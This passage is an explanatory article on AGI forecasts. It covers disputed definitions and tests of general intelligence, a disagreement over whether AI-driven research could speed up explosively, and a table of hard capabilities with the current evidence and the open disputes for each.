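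In January, Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, but his definition includes physical skill and creativity on the level of Einstein or Mozart. Proving an existing conjecture, even the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't meet that standard, because he thinks coming up with a great conjecture is much harder than proving one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another skeptic, answered the claim that AGI had arrived by pointing to ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed as a test. They had specified in advance that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which makes it harder for either side to change the standard afterwards.

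Ord and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what AI research requires. Ord thinks progress could become explosive if it consists mostly of small improvements that a machine can find by trying changes and keeping what works. If progress depends on rare new ideas, faster experiments will help less. Continual learning would be a good test, since people have worked on it for decades without finding a general solution. If an AI supplied the central idea for a method that let large models keep learning for months, the case for the earlier date would be much stronger.

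The table compares the capabilities by the kind of difficulty they pose.

| Capability | Sense in which it is hard | Best current evidence | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | Data: people seem to need far fewer examples | A model learned most ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person | Whether practice on similar games explains the result |
| Causal inference | Computation and data: the number of graphs explodes, and observation alone is not enough | Models find causes well in small artificial worlds | Whether they can do the same with slow, noisy experiments |
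| Learning after training | Expert judgment and evolutionary time | Models stay frozen, and memory systems achieved at most about a quarter of the possible gain on one benchmark | Whether notes and long contexts can replace changes to the network |
| Long tasks | Computation: planning is PSPACE-complete, and errors compound | Models finish software tasks that take a person about a week | How much success at tidy tasks reveals about messy jobs |
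| Physical action | Evolutionary time and data | Driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than people; robots do simple chores in new homes, with mistakes | Whether robots need more recordings or a better way to learn from video |
| Self-modification | Computation: proofs of improvement are out of reach, and tests are slow | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI | Whether AI research needs small steps or rare ideas |
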